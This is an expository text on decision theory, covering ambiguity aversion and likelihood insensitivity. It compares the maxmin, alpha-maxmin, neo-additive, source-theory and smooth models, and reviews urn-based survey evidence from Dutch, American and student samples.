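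Fox and colleagues attribute the result to how the traders judged probabilities. On this explanation, when a trader estimates the chances of several price ranges one by one, his estimates add up to more than his estimate for the combined range. His bets may then match his estimates exactly. Fox and Tversky (1998), in *A Belief-Based Account of Decision under Uncertainty*, developed this into a two-stage model, in which a person first judges how probable an event is and then weights that probability as she would a known chance. The model fitted their data on bets about the 1995 professional basketball play-offs and about economic indicators in a simulated economy. Wu and Gonzalez (1999), in *Nonlinear Decision Weights in Choice Under Uncertainty*, also found support for two stages. In their data, judged probabilities were subadditive near impossibility and certainty but added up correctly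 in between.

Index a does not depend on which account of these stages is right. It compares matching probabilities with P(E), which adds up by definition, even if the numbers a person would state do not. A trader whose separate estimates add up to too much therefore has a positive a even if he follows them exactly. The index measures the weak response but does not identify its cause, although in some models it represents the amount of ambiguity a person perceives.

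### Other uses of "sensitivity"

Theorists also use "ambiguity-sensitive preferences" to mean preferences that depart from ambiguity neutrality in any way. Ben's aversion qualifies, and so would a liking for unknown odds. Carla's answers barely respond to likelihood, and this insensitivity also makes her ambiguity-sensitive in the theorists' usage. From here on, "sensitivity" refers only to how strongly answers respond to likelihood.

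Klingebiel and Zhu (2023), in *Ambiguity aversion and the degree of ambiguity*, use "sensitivity" in another sense, to mean how much a person's aversion changes with the amount of ambiguity. They offered 98 students at a European business school €20 bets on eleven covered urns, each with 100 red and black balls. A die roll had determined how many were red. For one urn, the students knew only the possible contents. For each of the others, they saw a sample of one to twelve balls that research assistants had drawn one at a time with replacement.

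To put a number on the ambiguity that remained, Klingebiel and Zhu calculated how widely the possible chances of drawing red were still spread. If every chance is equally likely at the outset and y of n sampled balls are red, the variance is

(y + 1)(n − y + 1) / [(n + 2)²(n + 3)].

A sample of two red and six black balls gives a variance of 0.019, and one more black ball lowers it to 0.017. Students bet on both colours of each urn, and their bets gave a value of b for each urn. On average, b was 0.16 for the urn without a sample and 0.09 for the sampled urns. Among the sampled urns, b rose by about 0.08 on average when the variance rose from 0.01 to 0.04.

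Klingebiel and Zhu then fitted a line for each student. Aversion rose with the amount of ambiguity for 73 students and fell for 23. Forty students liked a little ambiguity but disliked larger amounts, and another nine did the reverse. The count of forty is less reliable than the average rise, because each student's line was fitted to ten urns and the choice lists moved in steps of ten balls. Rounding alone could shift b for a single urn by up to 0.10, so some lines probably crossed zero by chance.

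Students' individual lines predicted their aversion to an urn left out of the calculation better than their answers for the urn without a sample did. The typical error was 0.12 to 0.20 using the lines and 0.26 to 0.29 using those answers. Part of this advantage may come from using nine urns instead of one, which averages out careless answers.

Klingebiel and Zhu set a-insensitivity aside, but their data are relevant to it. They compared the students' matching probabilities with the probabilities a statistician would calculate from the samples. They estimated a slope of about 0.65 when the variance was 0.01 and 0.46 when it was 0.04. So when students had less information, they were more averse and also responded less to likelihood. These slopes cannot be converted directly into index a, because the students' beliefs may have differed from the statistician's probabilities. The statistician's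 calculation already allows for small samples being unreliable, but a student who trusted them even less would show the same weak response without any a-insensitivity.

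## Models that separate aversion from sensitivity

The indices a and b summarise a person's answers but don't explain them. Investor Y, with a = 0.6, responds weakly to likelihood. This may be because she has widely different probabilities in mind for the same event, or because she finds it hard to tell a 40% event from a 60% one. Models of choice under ambiguity explain such answers differently, and some don't allow weak sensitivity without aversion.

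Most of the models assume that people evaluate known chances by expected utility. If the prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0, a spin of the wheel with a known chance p of winning has an expected utility of p.

### Maxmin: judging a bet by its worst prior

Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the maxmin model its foundations in 1989. A person has a set C of priors, which are the probability distributions that she regards as possible. She values an option f by its lowest expected utility across the set:

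V(f) = min E_π[u(f)], taken over all priors π in C.

Her matching probability for an event is therefore the lowest probability that any of her priors gives it. Suppose her priors put the chance of a rise in a stock index anywhere from 40% to 60%. Her matching probability for a rise is 0.40. For no rise it is also 0.40, because the highest chance of a rise is 60%. The complement test gives b = 0.20, the width of her range. For any event E, b equals the width of her range of probabilities for E, because her matching probability for E is the lowest of those probabilities and her matching probability for the complement is one minus the highest.

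The main conditions in Gilboa and Schmeidler's model are certainty independence and Schmeidler's condition that people like mixtures. Certainty independence requires that a person who prefers f to g still does so after mixing both, in the same proportion, with a sure outcome. Expected utility requires this for mixtures with any third option, including an ambiguous one. Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone who meets these two conditions and a few standard ones chooses as if she had a set of priors and judged each option by the prior that is worst for it. They also prove that her choices determine the set uniquely.

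A unique set of priors still doesn't separate taste from perception. An investor with a range of 40% to 60% may have fairly good information and fear the worst, or she may have no idea about the index and a narrow range because she is only mildly cautious. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, show why this matters with a contract between an employer and a worker. An economist might ask how the best contract changes if the worker becomes more ambiguity-averse while both sides keep the same information about output. In the maxmin model, the worker becomes more averse only if his set of priors grows, and a larger set could equally represent worse information.

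If the economist treats the set of priors as information only, everyone in the model has the same extreme attitude, since a maxmin person is at least as averse as anyone else with the same priors. The model also rules out ambiguity seeking for any event. The worst prior can't give an event a higher probability than the other priors do, so no maxmin person would value a bet on one colour in ten at 34.5%, as the median Rotterdam student did.

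### Alpha-maxmin: a weight on the worst and the best

The alpha-maxmin model adapts a rule by the economist Leonid Hurwicz. A person looks at both the worst and the best prior for an option and puts weight α on the worst:

V(f) = α min E_π[u(f)] + (1 − α) max E_π[u(f)].

With α = 1 this is the maxmin model, and with α = 0 the person considers only the best case.

The weight separates taste from perception only if something other than the formula fixes the set of priors. *Differentiating Ambiguity and Ambiguity Attitude* (Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci, 2002) derives the set from the preferences that never reverse when both options are mixed with the same third option. In Ellsberg's urn, which holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green, someone may prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue. A coin toss is then added to decide whether she keeps her bet or gets a bet on green instead.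 Her overall chance of winning is now exactly one third if she starts with blue, whatever the urn contains, but anywhere from one sixth to one half if she starts with red. She may well switch to blue, because green hedges blue but not red.

Ghirardato and colleagues call a preference unambiguous if no such mixing can reverse it. They prove that each person has a single set of priors such that she unambiguously prefers f to g exactly when f has at least as high an expected utility under every prior in the set. The fewer unambiguous preferences she has, the larger the set, so they interpret its size as the ambiguity she perceives. Among people with the same set and the same utility function, those with a higher α are more ambiguity-averse.

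To connect α to the two indices, we need to know the shape of the set. A common choice, called ε-contamination, starts from one reference distribution Q and allows for an error of size ε. The priors are all the distributions of the form

(1 − ε)Q + εT,

where T can be any distribution at all. If event E is neither impossible nor certain, T can give it any probability from 0 to 1. The lowest prior probability of E is then (1 − ε)Q(E) and the highest is (1 − ε)Q(E) + ε. Putting weight α on the lowest and 1 − α on the highest gives

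m(E) = (1 − ε)Q(E) + (1 − α)ε.

Matching probabilities rise with Q(E), so Q supplies the ambiguity-neutral probabilities P. The slope of the line is 1 − ε, and index a is one minus the slope, so

a = ε.

The complement test gives index b. The two values of Q add to 1, so

b = 1 − m(E) − m(not E) = 1 − (1 − ε) − 2(1 − α)ε = (2α − 1)ε.

Index a is thus the width of the set of priors, while index b depends on both the width and the taste, α. Investors X and Y have the same b, even though their values of α differ widely.

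| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Index b | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Index a, equal to ε | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Priors for an event with P(E) = 0.5 | 45% to 55% | 20% to 80% |
| Weight α on the worst prior | 1 | 0.58 |

X perceives little ambiguity and assumes the worst about it, while Y perceives a great deal but is only slightly pessimistic about it. Measured by b, they are equally averse, but measured by α, X is far more averse. Both comparisons are correct, because b measures how much ambiguity lowers the value of an average bet, and α measures how pessimistically a person treats whatever ambiguity she perceives.

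A person's answers also show α directly. The gap P(E) − m(E) equals ε(P(E) − (1 − α)), so the person seeks ambiguity for events less likely than 1 − α and avoids it for events more likely than that. Y switches at about 42%. The Rotterdam students' median answers for the money urn give an α of about 0.59, which implies a switch at 41%, and those answers did change from seeking to aversion between 30% and 50%.

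Rearranging the formula for b gives α = ½(1 + b/a), so when a is small, small estimation errors can change α a lot. If b = 0.04 and a = 0.05, α is 0.9. If a researcher mistakenly estimates a as 0.10, the estimate of α drops to 0.7. When a = 0, there is only one prior, so the worst and best priors are the same and α has no meaning.

### How far aversion can exceed insensitivity

Since α lies between 0 and 1, the factor 2α − 1 lies between −1 and 1. Under ε-contamination, therefore,

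|b| ≤ a.

If a measures how much ambiguity a person perceives, then someone with a = 0 perceives no ambiguity to be averse to, so their ambiguity aversion, b, must also be 0. Ben takes ten points off every ambiguous bet, which gives him b = 0.20 and a = 0 and so breaks this limit.

The limit also follows without any assumption about priors. Suppose a straight line m = c + sP describes a person's matching probabilities for all events that are neither impossible nor certain. Matching probabilities can't be negative, so c must be at least 0, and they can't exceed 1, so c + s must be at most 1. Because a = 1 − s and b = 1 − s − 2c, the first condition means b ≤ a and the second means b ≥ −a. Ben's rule would give an event with a 5% chance a matching probability of −0.05, so he can follow it for events in the middle range but has to depart from it at the ends.

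A person with b greater than a can still be an alpha-maxmin chooser if her set of priors has a different shape. Suppose Ben regards as possible every distribution that differs from his reference distribution by no more than ten percentage points on any event. His priors for a gain in the index then run from 45% to 65%, and with α = 1 the model predicts the answer he gives, 0.45. The range is equally wide for all events whose likelihood is not close to 0 or 1, so his answers to those events rise one for one with likelihood and a is 0, although he perceives ambiguity. The equation a = ε therefore holds for ε-contamination but not for every set of priors.

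Whatever the shape, b for a pair of complementary events equals (2α − 1) times the width of the range for those events, so its sign depends only on whether α is above or below one half. If α is the same for two pairs of events, the model therefore rules out a person being averse on the complement test for one pair and seeking for the other.

### Weighting events without priors

Alain Chateauneuf, Jürgen Eichberger and Simon Grant proposed the neo-additive model in 2007. For every event that is neither impossible nor certain,

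m(E) = τ₀ + τ₁P(E),

where τ₀ and 1 − τ₀ − τ₁ are both at least 0. Hence a = 1 − τ₁ and b = 1 − 2τ₀ − τ₁. Substituting 1 − ε for τ₁ and (1 − α)ε for τ₀ turns this line into the alpha-maxmin line, so no bet can tell the two models apart. They differ in interpretation, because a neo-additive person needs only one probability distribution, in which she has limited confidence.

For an option with several outcomes, Y puts weight τ₁ = 0.40 on its expected utility, τ₀ = 0.25 on its best outcome and the remaining 0.35 on its worst. Suppose her utility is proportional to money and a fund will pay between €90 and €110, except for a one-in-a-million chance that it pays nothing. An insurer's guarantee of at least €90 would hardly change the expected payment, but it would raise the worst outcome from €0 to €90, so Y would pay about €31.50 for it. Baillon and colleagues object that the neo-additive and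 alpha-maxmin models overweight only the extreme outcomes and leave out attitudes to the ones in between, which matter for measures of financial risk such as value at risk.

Their source theory replaces the straight line with a curve. Each source S has additive probabilities P and its own weighting function w_S, and known chances have a weighting function w. A bet on E gets the weight w_S(P(E)), and the matching probability is the known chance with the same weight:

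m(E) = w⁻¹(w_S(P(E))).

Unlike the models above, this one allows for people distorting known chances. Baillon and colleagues illustrate it with one subject from an earlier experiment by Abdellaoui and colleagues, who bet on the French stock index, the CAC 40. His fitted curves give an even chance a weight of 0.41 when the odds are known and 0.34 when the bet is on the index. A known chance of 35% also gets a weight of 0.34, so his matching probability for an even chance on the index is 0.35. The same calculation for other likelihoods gives the following values.

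| P(E) | Matching probability |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.27 |
| 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.57 |

At the three middle likelihoods, these answers imply that a is about 0.63 and b is about 0.28. The complement test gives 0.29 when both events have an even chance, but 0.22 when one has a 10% chance and the other 90%. The two results would be equal if the answers lay on a straight line.

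In source theory, a person is averse to a source if the complement test never gives a negative result, and insensitive if her answers show bounded subadditivity. For the CAC 40 subject, the first 25 percentage points of likelihood add 0.27 to the matching probability, the second add 0.08, the third 0.10 and the last 0.54. Baillon and colleagues regard aversion as motivational and insensitivity as cognitive. In their account, both a larger set of priors and limited cognitive ability make people insensitive. Models in which a is purely the amount of perceived ambiguity do not include the effect of cognitive ability.

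They also distinguish indifference to ambiguity from neutrality. Carla passes the complement test, so she is indifferent to ambiguity, but her weak response to likelihood means she is not neutral. If a person is neither averse to a source nor drawn to it, and is exactly as sensitive to it as to known chances, then w_S and w must be the same function, which makes the person neutral.

Source theory does rule out some patterns, because additive probabilities must describe how a person ranks the events within one source. Dora's choices from the 90-ball urn break this rule. Her preference for red over green implies that "red or blue" is more probable than "blue or green", yet she would rather bet on "blue or green". A researcher therefore has to treat the events with known odds and the others as different sources, and in a less simple setting it may not be obvious which events belong to which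 source.

### The smooth model

Klibanoff and colleagues add beliefs about the priors themselves. A manager might consult several experts who give different chances of success for a venture, and also have a view about how credible each expert is. In the smooth model, μ gives the probability that each prior π is the right one, and a person values an option by

V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])].

She first calculates the expected utility of f under each prior, then transforms each result with an increasing function φ and averages them using μ. The curvature of φ represents her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is concave, she dislikes being unsure which expected utility is correct, much as a person with a concave utility function dislikes being unsure how much money they will get. The spread of the priors under μ is the ambiguity she perceives.

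Suppose an investor thinks the chance of a gain in the index is either 0.3 or 0.7, and finds the two equally likely. Her φ is the square root. A bet on a gain is worth

½√0.3 + ½√0.7 ≈ 0.692.

A wheel with a known chance p has expected utility p under every prior, so it is worth √p. It is worth as much as the bet on a gain when p = 0.692², which is about 0.479. A bet on no gain has the same two possible chances, so her answer is also 0.479 and b is about 0.04. If φ were a straight line, she would answer 0.50. If the priors were 0.1 and 0.9 and φ stayed the same, her answer would be 0.40 and b would be 0.20.

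Increasing the curvature of φ moves her answer closer to the worst prior. With φ(x) = −1/x¹⁰ and priors of 0.3 and 0.7, her answer is about 0.32. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that the model approaches maxmin with the same priors as ambiguity aversion goes to infinity.

The model has trouble with unlikely events. Averaging the priors with μ gives a single additive distribution, which an ambiguity-neutral person would use, so P(E) is the average of π(E). If φ is concave, the average of φ(π(E)) is never more than φ of the average. Therefore

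φ(m(E)) = E_μ[φ(π(E))] ≤ φ(P(E)),

and since φ is increasing, m(E) ≤ P(E). Nothing in this argument depends on how likely E is. For example, if the chance of drawing one colour from ten is either 0.02 or 0.18, with equal probability, then P(E) is 0.10 and the investor with the square root answers 0.08. More perceived ambiguity would lower her answer further, whereas in the alpha-maxmin model it can raise it. A convex φ has the opposite fault, because it implies ambiguity seeking for likely events too.

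Klibanoff and colleagues allow φ to be convex in some places and concave in others, which could produce ambiguity seeking for unlikely events and ambiguity aversion for likely ones. But φ applies to expected utility, so the probability at which a person switches from seeking to aversion would depend on the prize. Suppose utility is proportional to money and φ is convex below €10 and concave above it. The switch then comes at a 50% chance of winning if the prize is €20, but at 10% if it is €100, so the same person would avoid ambiguity with the larger prize for most of the events where she sought it with the smaller one. Baillon and colleagues reject the smooth model as an account of the fourfold pattern because they think attitudes to ambiguity depend mainly on events and only secondarily on outcomes. They cite tests in which event-based models, including their own method, fitted or predicted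 choices better.

The smooth model cannot describe Carla either. A person with a linear φ gives P(E) as her answer no matter how widely her priors are spread, so in this model perceived ambiguity affects people's choices only if they like or dislike it. In the alpha-maxmin model, however, someone with α = ½ has b = 0 and can still have any a up to 1.

### Can choices reveal taste and perception?

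In each model with priors, one part of the formula represents taste and another represents perception, but a researcher may not be able to recover the two parts from choices. Suppose an investor's matching probability is 0.4 both for a rise in the index and for no rise. Several alpha-maxmin descriptions, each with a different combination of taste and perception, fit her equally well.

| Prior probabilities of a rise | Weight α on the worst prior |
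|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 1 |
| 30% to 70% | 0.75 |
| 0% to 100% | 0.6 |

Further bets on the same two events would add no information, because her two answers already determine the value of every option that depends only on whether the index rises. According to Hartmann (2021), the alpha-maxmin model inherently allows the same preferences to be represented in more than one way. Bets on events of different likelihoods narrow the possibilities only if we assume a shape for the set of priors, such as ε-contamination.

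Ghirardato and colleagues avoid such an assumption by deriving the set from unambiguous preferences, but their method can recover a smaller set than the one that generated a person's answers, as it does for Y. Suppose three ranges of the index are equally likely and each is treated as a single outcome. Y values a bet on one of them at 0.383, a bet on two at 0.517 and a bet on all three at 1. To recover her priors, the method adds the outcomes to a bet one at a time and records the rises in value, which are 0.383, 0.133 and 0.483. Each order of the three outcomes gives one prior, and the set consists of these priors and their mixtures. An outcome's probability runs from 13% to 48% in this set, but from 13% to 73% in the ε-contamination set that generated her answers.

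No constant α fits Y's answers with the narrower set. She would need a weight of 0.29 on the worst prior for a bet on one outcome and a weight of 1 for a bet on two. Ghirardato and colleagues let the weight vary in this way in their general model. To make it constant, they add the condition that two options with the same lowest and highest expected utility must be equally good. In *The α-MEU model*, Eichberger, Grant and colleagues (2009) prove that with finitely many states, an alpha-maxmin person can satisfy all the conditions only if α is 0 or 1. They also give an example with infinitely many states in which the conditions can hold.

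Y's perceived ambiguity therefore depends on how finely the researcher divides the outcomes. If each of the three ranges covered several index values and her answers for those values stayed on the same line, the method would recover the wider span of 13% to 73% for each range.

The smooth model has a similar problem with ordinary bets. An investor who answers 0.42 for both a gain and no gain could have φ(x) = −1/x and priors of 0.3 and 0.7, or the milder φ(x) = √x and priors of about 0.13 and 0.87. Klibanoff and colleagues separate these cases with bets on the priors themselves, such as a bet that a particular expert is the best informed. They assume that people follow subjective expected utility in these bets, and that φ stays the same when a person's information changes.

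Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, argues against both assumptions with a pair of urns. The first urn holds balls labelled r, b or g, a third of them r and the rest b or g in unknown proportions. A draw from it determines the contents of a second urn with three balls. If the label is r, the second urn holds one red, one blue and one green ball. If the label is b, the second urn holds one red and two blue balls, and if the label is g, one red and two green. A person who avoids unknown odds should prefer betting on r to betting on b, and betting on "b or g" to betting on "r or g", as people do with Ellsberg's urn. But a bet on the label is a bet on which prior is right for the second urn, and these choices violate the expected utility that the model assumes for such bets.

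Epstein then supposes the person learns that at least 20 of the 90 balls in the labelled urn are b and at least 20 are g. A bet on drawing blue from the second urn should become more attractive, since there is less ambiguity. Yet by symmetry she still gives each label a probability of one third. If μ has not changed, only a change in φ can explain the higher value, so φ is not a fixed taste. Epstein concludes that economists have no justification for measuring φ with urn experiments and then using it to explain asset prices. He accepts that the model can compare two people who have the same μ.

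Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein left part of the information out of his description of the problem. The person is unsure about the contents of the labelled urn as well as which label will be drawn from it. In their version, this urn has six balls, two of them r, so there are five possible compositions, from four b and no g to no b and four g. The chance of drawing blue from the second urn ranges from 11% to 56%. Learning that there is at least one b and one g rules out the two extreme compositions, which narrows the range to 22% to 44%. With equal weights on the remaining compositions and the same square-root φ throughout, the matching probability for blue rises from 0.312 to 0.327 because μ has changed. The other choices in Epstein's example also follow.

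The reply answers the example, but it depends on the researcher knowing which compositions the person has in mind. Epstein had anticipated the larger description and objected that if the labelled urn existed only in the person's head, a researcher could always enlarge the description until it fitted the choices. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that a model can have implications that are untestable in one setting and testable in another, and that the description should include all the relevant information the person has. That rule settles what to include for physical urns. An investor in a stock index has no such list of compositions, and as Epstein notes, buying an asset is a bet on its returns, not on which probability law generates them. A researcher who asks only about the index would therefore have to assume either φ or μ to estimate the other.

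Nehring (2016) makes a more general objection, using maxmin as his example. A representation theorem restates a class of choices in compact mathematical form, and he argues that formal inference alone cannot establish anything beyond those choices. On this view, a set of priors that fits a person's answers is not evidence that she has several probabilities in mind.

Ghirardato and colleagues concede part of this. They call their set of priors "revealed" perception and attach no objective meaning to it. Someone who is aware of ambiguity but ignores it when choosing gets a single prior, just like someone who perceives none. The set also reflects any distortion of known chances. Comparing each bet with a wheel of fortune removes that distortion but still can't detect ambiguity that a person notices and ignores.

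## Survey questions that use urns

To calculate index a, a researcher needs each event's matching probability and its ambiguity-neutral probability, P(E). The older solution is to ask about an urn whose contents the respondent does not know, because the researcher can then work out P(E) without asking about the respondent's beliefs. If the urn holds balls of two colours, the respondent has no reason to think one colour is more likely than the other, so P(E) is 0.5 for each. With ten colours, P(E) is 0.1 for any one colour and 0.9 for the other nine together.

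### From colours to indices

One question about the two-colour urn is enough to estimate b. Let m(0.5) stand for the matching probability of an event whose P(E) is 0.5. By symmetry, the respondent would give the same answer for the other colour, so the complement test reduces to

b = 1 − 2m(0.5).

Someone who answers 0.45 has a b of 0.10. Her a is still unknown, as are those of investors X and Y, who also answer 0.45. To estimate a, the researcher has to ask about events of different likelihoods. Fay, an invented respondent, answers three questions.

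| Winning colours | P(E) | Fay's matching probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten | 0.1 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| One of two | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Nine of ten | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

Between the top and bottom rows, P(E) rises by 0.8 and Fay's answers rise by 0.50, so the slope is 0.50/0.8 = 0.625. Her middle answer lies on the same line, m = 0.1375 + 0.625P. Her a is therefore 1 − 0.625 = 0.375. Her average gap is 0.05, so her b is 2 × 0.05 = 0.10.

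The slope of the best-fitting line, and therefore a, depends only on the two outer answers, because the likelihood in the two-colour question is the average of the three. All three answers count equally towards b. If Fay carelessly gives 0.80 instead of 0.70 for the nine colours, her a falls by 0.125 and her b by only 0.067.

### A Dutch panel

In January 2010, the LISS panel's *Ambiguity Aversion and Household Portfolio Choice* questionnaire went to 2,491 members of Dutch households, and 1,933 completed it. After an example, respondents played three games of up to six rounds. In each round they chose between a known and an unknown chance of winning, and their choice determined the known chance in the next round. A game ended early if the respondent had no preference. Two control questions then repeated the first game with known chances based on its last round. Some households, chosen at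 random, played for a real prize of €15, and the rest played an imaginary game.

Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016), in *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample*, analysed the choices of 666 people who had played for real money. The three games covered a low, a middle and a high likelihood, which made it possible to estimate both indices. People with a higher insensitivity index (*a*) were less likely to own shares or a private business. Aversion was only weakly linked to share ownership, and the link was statistically significant only among people who regarded share returns as highly ambiguous.

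Low sensitivity could keep people out of the stock market by leading them to give too much weight to unlikely events, including a crash, and too little to the difference between a fair chance of profit and a good one. The causation could also go the other way, since running a business or following a portfolio may teach people to tell likelihoods apart.

### The American Life Panel

*Estimating ambiguity preferences and perceptions in multiple prior models* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2015) adapted the Dutch method for the American Life Panel, an internet panel that represents the US population. The questions called the urns "boxes" in case respondents did not know the word "urn". Box K started with 50 purple and 50 orange balls, and Box U held 100 balls in unknown proportions of the same colours. A purple ball won $15. As in the Dutch games, each choice determined the known chance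 of winning in the next round, for at most four rounds. Two more sets of questions used ten colours, the first with one winning colour and the second with nine. Each respondent played one choice for real money, and 1,590 of the 3,258 won the prize.

Unlike Ellsberg, the researchers asked about only one colour and did not let respondents choose it, so suspicion of Box U could be mistaken for ambiguity aversion. To check, they ran a second survey of 500 people and let half of them change the winning colour. Fewer than 1% did so, and average matching probabilities did not differ significantly between the two halves.

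The main results come from 2,991 people who answered every question and took at least two minutes. The table classifies them by their first choice in each set of questions.

| P(E) | Averse | Neutral | Seeking | Average matching probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 19% | 22% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 52% | 10% | 38% | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 58% | 13% | 30% | 0.71 |

This is the gains half of the fourfold pattern, found in a general population instead of a laboratory. About 81% of respondents were insensitive, meaning their gap was larger for nine colours than for one, and another 12% were over-sensitive.

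Dimmock and colleagues then fitted one line to everyone's answers, as if they came from a single alpha-maxmin decision-maker. The slope was 0.596 and the intercept 0.177, which under ε-contamination imply an ε of 0.40 and an α of 0.56. Index a is 0.40 and index b is only 0.05. The average American described by this line treats the chance of drawing one particular colour out of ten as anything from 6% to 46%.

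The fit rules out several simpler models. Maxmin requires α to be 1, and a set of priors that extends equally far above and below P(E), like the one that fits Ben's answers, requires a slope of 1. The estimates are far from both values. But the fitted model describes an average. It cannot describe the 12% who were over-sensitive, because their a is negative and a set of priors cannot have a negative width.

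Careless answers could also flatten the line, because there is much more room for error above the neutral answer than below it when P(E) is 0.1, and more room below it when P(E) is 0.9. The survey therefore included two check questions, which offered Box K with a chance of winning ten percentage points above the respondent's matching probability for the two-colour box and then ten points below it. About 42% of respondents contradicted themselves at least once. Among the 1,232 who answered both checks correctly, a was slightly higher, at 0.45, and α was almost the same, at 0.55. These contradictions therefore do not explain the insensitivity. Both checks concerned the two-colour box, so they are weaker evidence of how carefully people answered the ten-colour questions, which determine a.

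The estimates also depended on the order of the questions. α was 0.125 higher among the half of respondents who first answered questions about known risks. This difference is about twice the distance between the average of 0.56 and the neutral value of 0.5. Dimmock and colleagues connect it with the hypothesis that people dislike ambiguity more when they have just compared it with something less ambiguous. Earlier questions in a survey may therefore affect whether a population looks averse or neutral on average.

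Men and college graduates had a higher α and a higher a than women and people with only a high-school education. Older people had a slightly lower α. Dimmock and colleagues take graduates' higher α as evidence that aversion is a preference and not a failure of reasoning. Graduates' higher a does not fit well with the view that insensitivity comes from limited cognitive ability.

The American respondents were less ambiguity-averse than the Dutch ones. *Measuring ambiguity preferences* (Cavatorta and Schröder, 2019) gives the average Dutch matching probability for a 50-50 event as 0.40, compared with 0.48 in the United States. On that question alone, b is 0.20 for the Dutch and 0.04 for the Americans. In the Dutch sample, 68% were ambiguity-averse, 10% neutral and 22% ambiguity-seeking.

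### Aversion to urns and household portfolios

In *Ambiguity aversion and household portfolio choice puzzles* (Dimmock, Kouwenberg and colleagues, 2016), the same four researchers compared the American answers with what people did with their savings. They used only the two-colour question, so their measure is half of b. They asked about urns instead of shares to avoid reverse causality. Owning shares may make someone comfortable with bets on the stock market, but it is unlikely to change how she feels about coloured balls.

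About 23% of the sample owned shares outside their retirement plans. With wealth, income, education, financial literacy, trust and risk aversion held constant, someone whose ambiguity aversion was one standard deviation higher (about 0.43 on the scale of b) was 2.0 percentage points less likely to own any. That difference is as large as the one associated with $238,000 of wealth. It was 3.7 points among people with at least $500 in financial assets, who could more easily afford the costs of investing. It was larger still among those who had also passed the check questions, as one would expect if errors make a real relationship look weaker than it is.

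More averse people were also less likely to own foreign shares and more likely to own shares in their employer. Theories of ambiguity predict this, because an employee knows her own company better than she knows foreign ones. Risk aversion predicts the opposite, since foreign shares spread risk and an employer's shares tie a person's savings to her job. This makes it harder to argue that the urn question measures only a dislike of risk. Each result rests on fewer than 800 people, however, because the portfolio data came from other surveys that covered only part of the sample.

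Sample size may explain why the American result differs from the Dutch one, in which aversion mattered only for a subgroup. The American estimate of 2.0 points has a standard error of about one point with 2,943 people. In a sample of 666, the standard error would be about twice as large, and a two-point difference would usually go undetected.

A harder problem is that the main American regressions leave out *a*, which was the stronger predictor in the Dutch data. Dimmock and colleagues (2015) found that people who perceived more ambiguity also tended to have a higher α, with correlations between 0.2 and 0.4. Some of what looks like an effect of aversion on share ownership might therefore be due to low sensitivity.

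### Imaginary prizes and a shorter questionnaire

The American survey paid out $23,850 in real prizes, which few general-purpose surveys could afford. Dimmock and colleagues considered the cost justified because earlier experiments had found that rewards make answers about preferences more reliable. They used imaginary money for one question, in which drawing a purple ball meant losing $15. Real losses would have required giving people money first, which can itself change how they gamble. Earlier experiments had also found that real stakes made a significant difference for gains but not for losses. Answers to the loss question showed slight ambiguity seeking on average.

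Cavatorta and Schröder tested how well imaginary bets predict real ones. In 2013, 121 students at London colleges answered a series of questions about imaginary bets on a two-colour urn, and later in the same session filled in a choice list for real money. The average matching probability was 0.44 both times. But the rank correlation between students' answers in the two tasks was only 0.27, which means that many students who looked averse in one task did not in the other.

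The missing prize does not fully explain the low correlation. When 26 of the students repeated the real-money task five months later, the rank correlation with their first answers was only 0.39. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the correlation would not have been high even if both tasks had used real money. The choice list also moved in steps of ten percentage points, which obscures small differences between students. Imaginary bets therefore seem adequate for estimating a group's average aversion but much less adequate for ranking its members.

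Cavatorta and Schröder combined the imaginary urn with four statements that respondents rate for agreement, such as "Practically every problem has a solution". They chose this combination from two imaginary urn tasks and 46 statements because it best predicted the real-money answers, after a penalty for length. The whole set takes less than five minutes. In a new group of 99 students, its predictions correlated at 0.33 with the real-money answers, compared with 0.26 for the imaginary urn alone, so the four statements improved the prediction slightly.

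People who agree with the statement that they find it hard to choose when the outcome is uncertain unexpectedly receive points towards ambiguity seeking. Searching through so many combinations in a sample of 121 can produce chance results. The set of statements as a whole did predict answers in the second group, but it is difficult to say what this one measures.

The questionnaire cannot measure *a*, as Cavatorta and Schröder acknowledge, because its only bet has even odds. They left out more likely and less likely events to keep the experiment short. Researchers who relied on it could not have found the link between low sensitivity and share ownership in the Netherlands.

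### Are urns too strange?

l'Haridon, Vieider and colleagues (2018), in *Off the charts*, make the main case against urns, using their own experiment with 2,939 students in 30 countries. One urn held eight balls numbered from 1 to 8. The other also held eight balls with numbers in this range, but some numbers might be missing and others repeated. Students chose between sure amounts of money and bets on each urn, which gave a cash value for every bet. The researchers measured aversion by how much less a student would accept for a bet on the unknown urn than for the same bet on the known one, as a share of the amount at stake.

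On average, students in every country were ambiguity-averse for gains, and students in almost every country showed low sensitivity. A handful of national characteristics, such as income per head, explained 85% of the variation between countries for gains. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because there were many characteristics to choose from and only 30 countries.

Individual answers were far less orderly. Some pairs of bets differed only in whether the losing numbers paid €5 or nothing. A student should show similar aversion in both bets, but the correlation was 0.24 when one number in eight won and 0.53 when seven did. For gains, the likelihood of winning explained 19% of the remaining variation within students' answers, even with a separate effect for each student. Similar models explained 73% when l'Haridon and colleagues applied them to bets with known chances.

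Part of the noise comes from their method of subtracting one cash value from another. The difference contains the errors in both values but loses much of what they share, such as the student's attitude to risk. For the same pairs of bets, the cash values with known chances had correlations of 0.44 and 0.69, higher than those for the differences. Matching probabilities avoid the subtraction because respondents compare the two urns directly.

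l'Haridon and colleagues suspect that this helps only a little. They report that likelihood explained 43% of the variation within people's answers in the American survey, which is better than their own result but well below the 73% for known chances. They also liken the 42% of Americans who contradicted themselves to the 24% to 28% of inconsistent answers to their own bets on gains. That comparison is loose, since the American checks shifted a known chance by ten points and theirs changed the losing prize.

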